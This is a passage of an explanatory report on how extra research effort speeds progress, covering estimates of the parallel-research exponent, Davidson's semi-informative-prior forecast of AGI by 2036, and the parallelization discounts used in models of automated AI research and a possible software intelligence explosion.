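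Sequeira and Neves's estimate is the exponent on research resources with the existing stock of knowledge held fixed, so it corresponds to λ. Estimates were higher in studies that measured effort by labor and in those that used instrumental variables, which isolate changes in effort that have an outside cause. The higher instrumental-variable estimates suggest that ordinary regressions may underestimate λ, perhaps because difficult fields attract more researchers. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals and authors may have favored certain results.

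Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected their own set of estimates from earlier studies, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. Their symbols differ from those used here. Their γ is the exponent on research labor, which is λ here, and their θ is the exponent on the stock of knowledge, which is 1 − β here. Their β is the exponent on research capital, such as computers and laboratory equipment, and is unrelated to difficulty.

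Porter and Stern's analyses of patenting across industrialized countries gave the widest range, 0.20 to 0.85. A 1988 study of American patents by Hall and colleagues gave 0.16 to 0.34, and one by Pakes and Griliches gave 0.56. The estimates of θ varied even more, from 0.02 to 1.44. If θ were 1.44, β would be −0.44, and progress would get easier as knowledge accumulated.

Because γ applies to labor alone, it understates the effect of expanding the whole research effort. If a field doubles both its staff and its equipment, the relevant exponent is the sum of the labor and equipment exponents. Equipment accounts for between 3% and 20% of research spending in most American science and engineering. With a labor exponent of 0.4, the value Besiroglu and colleagues used for illustration, the sum would be between 0.41 and 0.50 if the exponents are proportional to spending shares. The gap between γ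 and the sum is larger in deep learning, where they estimated that research depends about five times as heavily on capital.

Patents are also an uncertain measure of progress. A firm that doubles its research might pursue more ambitious inventions and file only 15% more patents, even though its technology advances much faster. Estimates from individual firms may not apply to a whole field, as in the research races.

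Here are the estimates on the common scale, for a goal 20 years away at constant effort.

| Source | Output | λ | Wait with ten times the effort, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US productivity, chips, crops | 1 (assumed) | 2.0 |
| Erdil and colleagues | US productivity | 1.33, standard error 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.39, standard error 0.08 | 8.1 |
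| Sequeira and Neves | New knowledge, average of studies | About 0.2 | 12.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Mostly patents, earlier studies | 0.10 to 0.85 | 15.9 to 2.8 |

Of the two values near 1, one is an assumption and the other is an estimate with a huge standard error. The more precise estimates are lower, but they concern chess tests and patents, which are further from what most forecasters want to know.

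### Changes in government funding

Outside shocks to funding could change research effort independently of the technology, as across-the-board budget cuts could in weapon programs. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens classified all significant postwar changes in research appropriations at five major US federal agencies. When Congress appropriated more for nondefense research, various measures of innovation rose, and so did business productivity in the long run. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated returns of 140% to 210%.

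This is much stronger evidence than the yearly US data that research effort matters. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy also points out that it has an advantage over studies of single programs, whose results may not represent government research in general. Results from a single large change, such as the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003, may not either.

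However, a rate of return depends on the value of the research as well as on λ, so it is not an estimate of λ. Suppose a field spends $10 million a year, produces benefits worth $100 million, and has a λ of 0.2. An extra 1% of spending costs $100,000 and raises the benefits by 0.2%, or $200,000, which is a return of $2 per extra dollar. A field with the same spending, a λ of 0.5, and benefits of $40 million would have the same return. A field can therefore have high returns despite heavy duplication if its research is valuable enough.

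Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate their returns from the elasticity of output with respect to government research capital, the accumulated result of past spending. In Jones's equation, a permanent 1% increase in a steadily growing research effort eventually raises the level of technology by λ/β percent. Long-run effects on productivity therefore mainly help estimate this ratio, which was already easier to estimate than λ. The initial change in the growth rate would reveal more about λ, but it is harder to measure because research takes time to affect productivity.

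The delay between research funding and productivity gains is substantial. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, modeled what would happen if Congress fully funded the research increases it had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Productivity would begin to rise within a few years, but the gain would take seven years or more to reach 0.2% to 0.4%. If research toward a particular goal has similar delays, money that arrives five years before the expected date of success will do little to bring that date forward, even if λ is high.

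### From a field to a single goal

Jones's equation describes the average progress of a field, while a forecaster usually wants the date of one achievement. More effort can affect the two very differently. Suppose a field has 100 projects with ten researchers each, and a sponsor doubles the workforce by starting 100 more projects of the same kind. The field now produces twice as much, so its λ is 1. But none of the original projects finishes sooner, so ε is 0 for each of them. Trozzo's count of new aircraft had the same weakness.

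A sponsor can increase the effort on one goal tenfold by moving researchers from the rest of the field, while the field's total effort stays the same. The field's history is then of little help in predicting the result, and the closest evidence comes from projects that sponsors hurried.

Work outside the field also complicates the estimates. Bloom and colleagues had to choose cases where they could match research spending to the technology it improved. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team gave up on studying the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. If half of the progress toward a goal comes from other fields, doubling the field's own staff raises the pace by at most 50% when λ is 1. With a 50% increase, the time falls by a third instead of a half, and ε is 0.58.

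A field's progress can also slow without a particular breakthrough becoming less likely. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* describes a framework by Samuel Kortum (1997) in which ideas are random draws from a probability distribution. Suppose the chance that a draw exceeds level x is x^(−3), and the field's technology is the best draw so far. Doubling that record takes about eight times as many draws in total, so proportional progress slows as the record rises, with a β of 3. But every draw has the same chance of exceeding a fixed, distant target. With a constant number of independent draws a year, the hazard is constant and ε is 1.

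In that case a forecaster should count draws, which means researcher-years if nobody duplicates work. If the goal instead requires the whole field to reach some unknown level, and each 1% of progress is equally likely to be enough, the natural unit is a percentage increase in accumulated effort. Under either assumption, a permanent increase in an otherwise constant effort rate gives an ε of λ. The two assumptions differ in how strongly past failures should count against future success, because a year's work is a smaller percentage of the total in an old field than in a new one.

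## Counting trials toward AGI in years, researcher-years or compute, 2021

The choice between counting researcher-years and counting percentage increases is central to Davidson's 2021 AGI forecast for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagined someone in isolation since 1956 who had learned only how much time, labor and computing went into AI research each year, and that AGI did not yet exist. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

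### Four inputs

To make Laplace's rule usable, Davidson let the forecaster choose a first-trial probability, a number of "virtual successes", a start date and the definition of a trial.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success that the forecaster assigns to the first trial before seeing any failures. If it is 1/N, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(N + n/v),

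where v is the number of virtual successes. The name comes from a way of picturing the starting belief. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is like having already seen 300 imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. With more virtual successes, the imaginary record is longer and real failures change the forecast less.

For example, suppose a forecaster begins with a 1/100 chance of success a year and then sees 50 years of failure. The chance for the next year falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was much too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the chance is 1/100 a year. He thought the drop to 1/105 was too small, and settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1.

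To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken. His 11 examples of successful science and engineering efforts took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failed efforts missing from that list, he thought a field like AI should have about a 25% chance of reaching its central goal within a century, which implies 1/300 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. The record of technologies that transformed work and society suggested the chance for AGI should be below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

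The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson mainly used 1956, which gives 64 failed years by 2020. With one virtual success, the chance of no success in the next k trials is

(N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k).

For the 16 years to 2036, this is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI is 4.2%.

That answer depends mostly on the first-trial probability. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, and the first-trial probability accounts for 300 of the 364. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 lowers the 2036 forecast to 1.5%, and one of 1/100 raises it to 8.9%. Starting the count in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the central forecast only to 4.8%. According to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, the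 comparison cases behind the first-trial probability and the upward adjustments from other definitions of a trial matter most in the framework.

The first-trial probability also fixes the problem that Laplace's rule has with trial length. A forecaster who switches from years to months can keep the 2036 forecast at 4.2% by lowering the first-trial probability to about 1/3,600.

### Adjusting for a fast-growing field

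Counting trials in calendar years doesn't account for the size of the field. To include it, Davidson defines a trial in his second forecast as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever put into AI.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate for long enough, the total number of researcher-years grows at the same rate. A field growing by 11% a year therefore gets a constant number of trials each year, more than twice as many as a field growing by 4.3%. Davidson took 4.3% as the growth rate of an ordinary field because it was the average growth rate of US research effort from 1930 to 2014. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as it gets from counting calendar years.

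For AI itself he used 11%, based mainly on the growth of peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years. Each calendar year then counts as 11/4.3, or about 2.6, ordinary years. The 64 past failures become 164, and the 16 future trials become 41. The formula gives a 463/504 chance of no success, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8%.

The larger number of trials gives the field more chances to succeed by 2036, but it also makes the failure up to 2020 stronger evidence that AGI is hard, so the forecast rises less than 2.6-fold. The next table uses Davidson's results for other growth rates, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year.

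| Growth of AI research, % a year | Ordinary years per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 6.0% |
| 11 | 2.6 | 7.9% |
| 16 | 3.7 | 9.7% |
| 21 | 4.9 | 11% |

The evidence on growth covered this whole range. Attendance at the largest AI conferences rose by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one count of AI publications rose by 3% a year over roughly the same decade. The reference rate matters about as much. If an ordinary field grows by 8.6% a year, the top of the range Davidson found for individual fields, the central forecast is 5.1%.

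### Three ways to count researchers

Davidson considered three researcher-based definitions of a trial.

| Trial | Trials in one year | Trials per year when the field grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Proportional to the number of researchers | Rise exponentially |
| A 1% increase in the researchers working that year | Proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers | Rise by a fixed amount each year |
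| A 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years | Proportional to the percentage growth of the total | Stay constant |

The middle definition restarts the count of trials each year. If the count starts from one researcher and each 1% increase is a trial, 100 researchers provide 463 trials in a year and 1,000 provide 694, so ten times as many researchers yield 50% more trials. The equivalent parallel exponent falls as the field grows, from 0.22 at 100 researchers to 0.11 at 10,000. Davidson thought the results looked plausible but that the definition had less theoretical support than the cumulative one.

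Davidson gave two main reasons for rejecting plain researcher-years. First, counting trials this way concentrates the forecast in a short period. With one virtual success, the chance of having succeeded rises from 24% to 76% as total effort increases tenfold. At 11% annual growth, that takes about 21 years, so about half of the probability falls in that period. He considered this far too precise for a goal whose difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

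Second, a forecaster who counts researcher-years never becomes more pessimistic as long as the field keeps growing. If it grows at 11% a year, each year's work adds about 11% to all previous work, which implies about a 10% chance of success every year, even after a thousand years of failure. If each trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in cumulative research, the annual chance slowly declines.

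The first objection is weaker if parallel work is partly wasted. Suppose a year with R researchers counts as R^λ, and λ is 0.4. The weighted total then grows by 4.4% a year instead of 11%, and the same half of the probability is spread over 52 years. The seemingly unreasonable result of the researcher-year count therefore comes partly from setting λ to 1. The second objection is also somewhat weaker, because the permanent annual chance is lower, at about 4%, though it still never declines over time.

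### Deriving percentage steps

Davidson's theoretical argument for the cumulative definition starts from the Jones equation with λ equal to 1, so that A^β/β rises by k × R each year. Adding up all past years gives

A^β/β = k × C,

where C is cumulative researcher-years. The technology level, A, is therefore proportional to C^(1/β), and 1% more cumulative research always raises it by about 1/β percent. If β is 0.5, for example, 1% more research brings about 2% more technology.

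Davidson then assumed that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years also has the same chance as any other. Any value of β above 0 gives the same count, because β changes the size of every step equally.

If β is 0, progress doesn't get harder and each 1% improvement takes a fixed number of researcher-years, so the right trial is a researcher-year. Davidson rejected β = 0 because of the evidence Jones had used against Romer's model. But researcher-years can also be the right unit when β is well above 0, as in Kortum's model, so evidence that a field's progress is getting harder doesn't determine how to count trials toward one breakthrough.

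Davidson acknowledged that the cumulative definition "omits the benefits of spreading out research over serial time". Under it, 1,000 researchers working for one year count the same as ten working for a century, although the ten could learn from each result before starting the next experiment. He also pointed out that none of the three definitions counts a field's growth as evidence. Funders may have hired more AI researchers because earlier work had gone well, in which case the growth is a reason for optimism.

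### Compute as a trial

In the third forecast, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power, or compute, used to develop any one AI system. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson needed to know how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition benchmark 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. If cumulative research grew by 11% a year, it roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute.

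He assumed the count began with one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these make about 59 doublings of compute, which on his scale equal about 12 doublings of research, or 193 years of an ordinary field. If the price fell another hundredfold by 2036 and the largest training run cost $100 million, the next 16 years would add the equivalent of 37 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI would be 7%. If the largest run cost $100 billion instead, the chance would be 13%.

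Two other methods based compute requirements on biology, one on the computation in a human brain over 30 years and the other on all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. Both gave higher forecasts, as did a model that spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. Davidson's average over all the compute methods was 15%.

This definition implies an extreme view of parallel work, because only the largest system counts. A laboratory adds no trials by running ten training runs of the existing record size, but it adds 231 by pooling the same compute into one run ten times as large. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but he found the largest run easier to measure and forecast.

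His overall estimate combined the three kinds of trial. He started with a weight of 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifted weight toward the assumptions that made the failure to develop AGI by 2020 less surprising. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

### Two separate choices

Counting trials by effort involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is the exponent λ, which sets how much more a year counts when more researchers are working. The second is whether the chance of success is the same for each equal amount of this weighted effort or for each equal percentage increase in it.

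λ concerns people working at the same time. The choice of steps describes how the search changes as work accumulates, and it would matter even in a field with one researcher. After 50 years alone, that researcher's next year is either one more trial like the others or only a 2% increase in the total.

Davidson's calendar-year count sets λ to 0 and uses equal steps. His researcher-year count also uses equal steps but sets λ to 1. His preferred count keeps λ at 1 but uses percentage steps. Moving from calendar years to his preferred count changes both λ and the type of step, so the rise in the forecast from 4% to 8% does not isolate the effect of either change.

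In a footnote, Davidson wrote that allowing for diminishing returns to parallel research would not change his results. The reason is easy to derive. If a year with R researchers counts as R^λ and R grows at a rate g, the weighted total eventually grows at λ × g, so the number of 1% steps each year is proportional to λ × g. The same is true of the ordinary field that he used to set the first-trial probability. The ratio between the two fields is

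(λ × 11)/(λ × 4.3) = 11/4.3,

and λ cancels. This requires λ to be above 0 and the same in both fields. Growth must also have lasted long enough for the earliest years to be a small part of the total.

Under steady growth, Davidson's preferred count is equivalent to counting calendar years, with each year of AI research counting as 2.6 years in an ordinary field. His 8% therefore doesn't depend on how much researchers duplicate one another's work, and it isn't evidence about λ.

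Equal steps give a very different result. The next table leaves out the first-trial probability and applies Sevilla and Erdil's continuous version of Laplace's rule to a field that grows by 11% a year, has no success from 1956 to 2020 and continues to 2036.

| λ | Chance of success by 2036 with equal steps | With equal percentage steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 20% |
| 1 | 83% | 20% |

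Counting calendar years also gives 20%. These probabilities are too high as forecasts of AGI, for the reason Davidson gave against Laplace's rule, but the differences between them come entirely from the two choices. A forecaster whose field is growing steadily can ignore λ when counting percentage steps, but λ matters more than almost anything else when counting equal steps.

### When effort surges

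λ returns even with percentage steps if effort jumps instead of growing steadily. Spending on the largest AI training runs, for example, rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018.

A tenfold jump in effort immediately multiplies the rate of trials by 10^λ, which is 10 if λ is 1, 2.5 if λ is 0.4 and 1 if λ is 0. With equal steps, each year at the new level has 10^λ times as many trials as it would otherwise have had. With percentage steps, the factor applies only at the moment of the jump, because the additional work enlarges the total and each further 1% takes more effort than the last.

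Suppose a field that has grown by 11% a year becomes ten times as large overnight and then keeps growing at the old rate. The middle columns below give the number of trials under percentage steps, measured in years' worth of trials at the old pace. The last column uses Davidson's central first-trial probability and 64 years of earlier failure.

| λ | First year | First 5 years | First 16 years | Chance of AGI within 16 years |
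|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as no jump) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 23.3 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 16% |

In the very long run, the jump adds about 21 years' worth of trials at the old pace for any λ above 0, as in the earlier calculation of how much time extra effort saves. A lower λ delays the extra trials. In the first five years, a field with a λ of 1 gets about 14 extra years' worth, while one with a λ of 0.2 gets fewer than three.

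Davidson's preferred definition sets λ to 1, so it would count too many trials for a recent surge in research effort if much of the added work is duplicated. The error would be largest in forecasts for the next few years. It would also lead a forecaster to read too much into the fact that a past surge did not produce AGI.

### When counting years is good enough

With equal steps, it is possible to say how far effort can vary before the choice of unit causes serious errors. Suppose each year of one period has m times as much effort as each year of another. The more intensive year should count m^λ times as much. Someone who counts calendar years gives the two years the same weight, and is therefore off by a factor of m^λ. The error stays below a factor of two only if

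λ < ln 2/ln m.

Counting researcher-years instead overweights the more intensive year. It gives that year m times the weight, which is too much by a factor of m^(1−λ). This factor is below two only if λ is greater than 1 − ln 2/ln m.

| Difference in effort (m) | Counting years is within a factor of two if λ is below | Counting researcher-years is within a factor of two if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
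| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When research effort differs by no more than a factor of four, at least one of the simple counts is always accurate to within a factor of two. For larger differences, neither count is that accurate over a middle range of elasticities, and this range soon widens to cover most plausible values. At a tenfold difference, it includes the estimate of 0.39 from chess software but not the average of about 0.2 from studies of patents and other new knowledge. At a hundredfold difference, it includes both. With an elasticity of 0.2, counting years is off by a factor of 1.6 at a tenfold difference and 2.5 at a hundredfold difference.

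A factor of two in the weights makes a moderate difference to the estimate. In the earlier example, a field fails for 30 years and then has ten times the staff for ten years. Counting calendar years gave a 25% chance of success over those ten years, but if λ is 0.3, the correct figure is 40%.

The rule applies to two periods that each have roughly constant effort. In a field that grows throughout, the forecaster can compare average annual effort in the years of failure with that in the forecast period. If AI research grew by 11% a year from 1956 to 2036, average annual effort would be about 17 times as high after 2020 as before. Counting years would then be within a factor of two only if λ were below about 0.25.

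### Steps in sequence

Under all of these counts, the first trial is as likely to succeed as any later one. But nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the necessary earlier steps had not happened. Davidson examined two variations to see how much this assumption matters.

In his conjunctive model, AGI requires several achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and researchers can pursue them in any order. In his sequential model, they must complete the steps in order, with at most one per trial. He adjusted both models so that the chance of AGI within a century of starting stayed at 25%, as in the simple model.

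Both models assign a much lower probability to early success and a somewhat higher probability to later success. With ten sequential steps, the annual chance of AGI exceeds the simple model's after about 50 years, then stays within a factor of about two of it. In the conjunctive model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

Adding requirements raises the forecast because the models hold the 100-year chance at 25%, so probability removed from the early decades moves to the later ones. The models also condition only on AGI not having arrived by 2020, which leaves open the possibility that a single step remains. The forecast is much lower if the forecaster knows that several independent achievements are still missing. If three remained after 64 years of effort on each, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.8%, even with Laplace's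 generous 50% chance for each achievement in its first year.

The sequential model sets a minimum calendar time only if its trials are calendar years. With yearly trials, ten steps take at least ten years. If a trial is an amount of research effort, a large enough workforce can complete ten trials in a month. Adding steps to a researcher-based count therefore makes early success less likely, but it doesn't account for experiments that take a fixed time to run.

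### Objections

Two of Davidson's academic reviewers, Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, objected that research is not a series of identical, independent trials, as did commenters online. Davidson replied to the reviewers at length. His main answer was that the trials are a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort required, and that a forecaster can judge the distribution directly. He argued that any other reasonable distribution with the same starting belief, the same response to failure and the same growth in inputs would change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two. He admitted that this argument was not conclusive.

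The reply works well for the shape of the distribution, and the sequential model supports it. It works less well for outside events that would change the chance of success, because a record of failures doesn't include them, whichever unit the forecaster counts. For example, a government could ban AI research, a war could destroy chip factories, or a breakthrough could make the next decade much more promising than the last.

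A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of the same guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, accepted a series of trials as a reasonable simplification but objected to the first-trial probability. The commenter doubted that there is a clear-cut first trial, or that it could have a sensible probability, and called the resulting forecast "useless".

Davidson chose 1/300 because it implies a 25% chance of success within a century, which many people can form an opinion about, so he did not need to identify a particular first attempt. The critic is more convincing about how much the forecast depends on this opinion. A forecaster who thinks the chance within a century is 9% will get 1.5% for 2036 instead of 4.2%, and counting researchers more carefully will not remove that difference.

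Another worry is that the same method would give absurdly high probabilities to fanciful projects, such as turning lead into gold cheaply. Davidson replied that such projects would have a lower first-trial probability, a much earlier start date and a higher initial chance of being impossible. Few people work on them today, so they also have few new trials. This answer is persuasive, though it confirms that the result depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment about each project.

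Allowing that AGI may be impossible also limits how far an optimistic first-trial probability can raise the forecast. If a forecaster initially gives impossibility a 20% chance, the forecast for 2036 is 7.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/50 but only 5.9% with one of 1/10. The higher probability makes AGI more likely to have arrived by 2020 if it is possible, so its absence is stronger evidence that it is impossible.

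*Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), written before the report appeared, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Davidson's published summary lists his main inputs and results, but the assumption about parallel work appears only in a footnote to the Jones equation. A reader could easily apply his researcher-year count to a field during a surge in research effort without realizing that the count sets λ to 1.

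### The assumptions after 2021

Davidson calculated his probabilities in 2021 using projections of spending and research growth up to 2036. His lower spending projection, which he described as conservative, put the cost of the largest training run at $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

Dropping the $100 million case changes the result only slightly. With Davidson's central settings, a largest run of $1 billion by 2036 gives about a 9% chance of AGI, compared with 7% at $100 million and 13% at $100 billion. The differences are small because each trial is a percentage increase in compute, so a thousandfold difference in spending adds only ten doublings to the about 59 that occurred before 2020.

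The forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the growth of research either. If growth had risen from 11% to 21% a year in 2020 and stayed there, the forecast would rise from 8% to 12%. If growth had fallen to 3%, the forecast would be just under 6%. Both results assume a λ of 1, and a lower λ would bring them closer to 8%. A larger error could come from measuring the field's growth by published papers, since companies do not publish all of their research.

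Davidson calculated that someone who could also rule out AGI by 2025 should lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain and partly because there are more failures to count. He deliberately left what people have learned about the abilities of AI systems out of both estimates, and wrote that people should rely less on his forecast the more confident they are in their direct evidence about AI progress.

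## Discounts for parallel work in models of automated AI research, from 2023

The parallel exponent, λ, matters most when research effort rises suddenly, as many forecasters now expect it to in AI research. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow, without recruiting or training anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If AI labor keeps growing this fast after AI matches human researchers, the research workforce could multiply within months. Anyone modeling this has to decide how much to discount the extra labor.

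### More workers and faster workers

AI researchers could differ from human ones in speed as well as in number. Ten copies working side by side may all try the same idea, and none of them can use a result that another has yet to finish. A single copy that thinks ten times as fast avoids both problems. It does ten years of thinking in one year, in the usual order, and learns from each result before it starts the next step. Modelers who make this distinction apply λ to the number of workers but not to their speed, so N workers who each think v times as fast as a person supply

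v × N^λ

units of labor. If λ is 0.4, 50 times as many workers are worth the same as making the existing staff about 5 times as fast, because 50^0.4 is 4.8. In the other direction, doubling everyone's speed is worth having 5.7 times as many workers.

Fast thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that is waiting for chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore includes a second input, the computing power available for experiments. (A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that comes from better software alone.) The pace of software progress is proportional to

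(v × N^λ)^α × K^(1 − α),

where K is computing power and α is the weight on labor. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, then imagines a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much cognitive labor. The first and last rows of the next table show what would happen if all of it came in one form.

| Change, with computing power fixed | Effect on the pace of software progress |
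|---|---|
| 900 times the workers at human speed | × 7.7 |
| 30 times the workers | × 2.8 |
| 30 times the speed | × 5.5 |
| 30 times the workers, each 30 times as fast | × 15 |
| The same workers, each 900 times as fast | × 30 |

In this model, the exponent on the number of workers is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If a goal is 20 years away at constant effort, having ten times as many workers would cut the wait to 10 years, while making the same workers ten times as fast would cut it to 6.3 years.

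Besides using the formula, Forethought asked five AI researchers how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Because Forethought credits software with half of all AI progress, it converted this to a factor of 10 for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the factor for software came out at 28. Forethought settled on a range from 2 to 32, centered on 8. The researchers were predicting the effect of a change hundreds of times larger than any they had seen, so their answers have the same weakness as managers' guesses about a tenfold budget.

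### The values in use

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of human work to automating nearly all of it, set λ at 0.7. With that value, full automation arrived in 2040 under Davidson's best-guess settings and in 2027 under his aggressive settings. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering λ to 0.1 delays the first date by five years and the second by two. These delays are small for such an extreme change, since ten times as many researchers speed up progress fivefold at 0.7 but by only 26% at 0.1. They are probably small because the model also includes rising spending on computing power, which λ does not discount.

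The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets λ at 0.5 for coding labor by default, so quadrupling the number of coders has the same effect as doubling their speed. The group now forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than it did with its previous model, largely because it expects smaller speed-ups from AI before then.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has discussed values of λ between 0.4 and 0.55 in online comments. A value of 0.4 makes 1,000 researchers equivalent to 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which seemed reasonable to him, but also to one researcher working 16 times as fast, which did not. He thought 0.4 was plausible for an expansion from present staffing but too low for the whole range down to one person, and gave a median of about 0.55 for the expansions he considered likely. A λ that falls as staff grows would fit both judgments.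 In 2025, he and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used one that falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

Greenblatt said he had chosen 0.4 because it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and he believed it came from studies of software engineering, which he did not name. Two of the software estimates are close to 0.4, but neither justifies using it for a fiftyfold increase in effort. The 0.39 from the chess program Stockfish is based on the number of tests, not engineers. The 0.45 implied by the COCOMO II penalty for finishing in three-quarters of the normal time covers only a doubling of staff.

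Some estimates in the literature are lower than 0.4. Putnam's equation for software schedules and the average of studies on patents and other new knowledge both give about 0.2, at which 50 times as many workers make the work only 2.2 times as fast. Using 0.4 as the pessimistic case therefore leaves out much of the evidence.

### The slow-corporations comparison

Greenblatt and Lifland used their λ in a thought experiment about three companies. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has one-fiftieth of the time, or about a week for each of NormalCorp's years. It also has one-fifth of the staff and no researchers of above-median ability, but it has the same total computing power. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's time and 50 times its staff, all world-class.

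They guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argued that if losing that much labor slows progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and their best guess for AutomatedCorp was about 20 times. Someone who expects SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to be barely faster has to explain why returns to labor drop sharply just above the present level. They imagined aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and could make the same argument about thinking at human speed.

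Forethought's formula gives similar answers. With λ at 0.4 and equal weights on labor and computing, SlowCorp is 10 times slower than NormalCorp, even before accounting for the ability of its staff. The next table gives the formula's results for AutomatedCorp, again ignoring ability and using equal weights for every value of λ.

| Source of λ | λ | Speed-up worth the same as 50 times the workers | Pace with 50 times the workers, each 50 times as fast |
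|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 0.7 | 15.5 | × 28 |
| Forethought | 0.6 | 10.5 | × 23 |
| Greenblatt, median | 0.55 | 8.6 | × 21 |
| AI Futures Project | 0.5 | 7.1 | × 19 |
| Greenblatt, harsh case | 0.4 | 4.8 | × 15 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 0.7 falling to 0.3 | 3.2 to 15.5 | × 13 to 28 |

The models' disagreement about λ changes the overall speed-up by only about a factor of two. Half of the gain comes from speed, meaning it does not depend on λ, and the weight on computing shrinks the remaining differences.

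Commenters objected that SlowCorp is a poor guide. It could not complete an ordinary large training run, because those take longer than a week, and its methods would suit a company with far more people per chip. If companies had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints, engineers would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the tuning. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. Another commenter doubted the other half of the comparison, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

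The first objection weakens the argument that SlowCorp's troubles reveal much about labor. It also applies to AutomatedCorp, which would start with methods designed for human staff and might take time to use its workforce well.

### When computing power is scarce

The symmetry between the slow and fast companies depends on how easily labor can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a model in which this can vary. It replaces the effort rate in the Jones equation with a quantity, F, that combines computing power for research, K, with labor, L:

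F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The weight on computing is γ. The new quantity, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm raises its computing per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, labor and computing are substitutes, and a large staff can make up for having few chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers with no chips to test their ideas soon add little. If σ equals 1, F has the same form as Forethought's formula.

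The next table assumes that λ is 1, meaning no labor is duplicated, that computing and labor start with equal weights, and that only labor increases.

| σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 100 times the labor | Measured exponent, tenfold increase | Measured exponent, hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 4.6 | × 35 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
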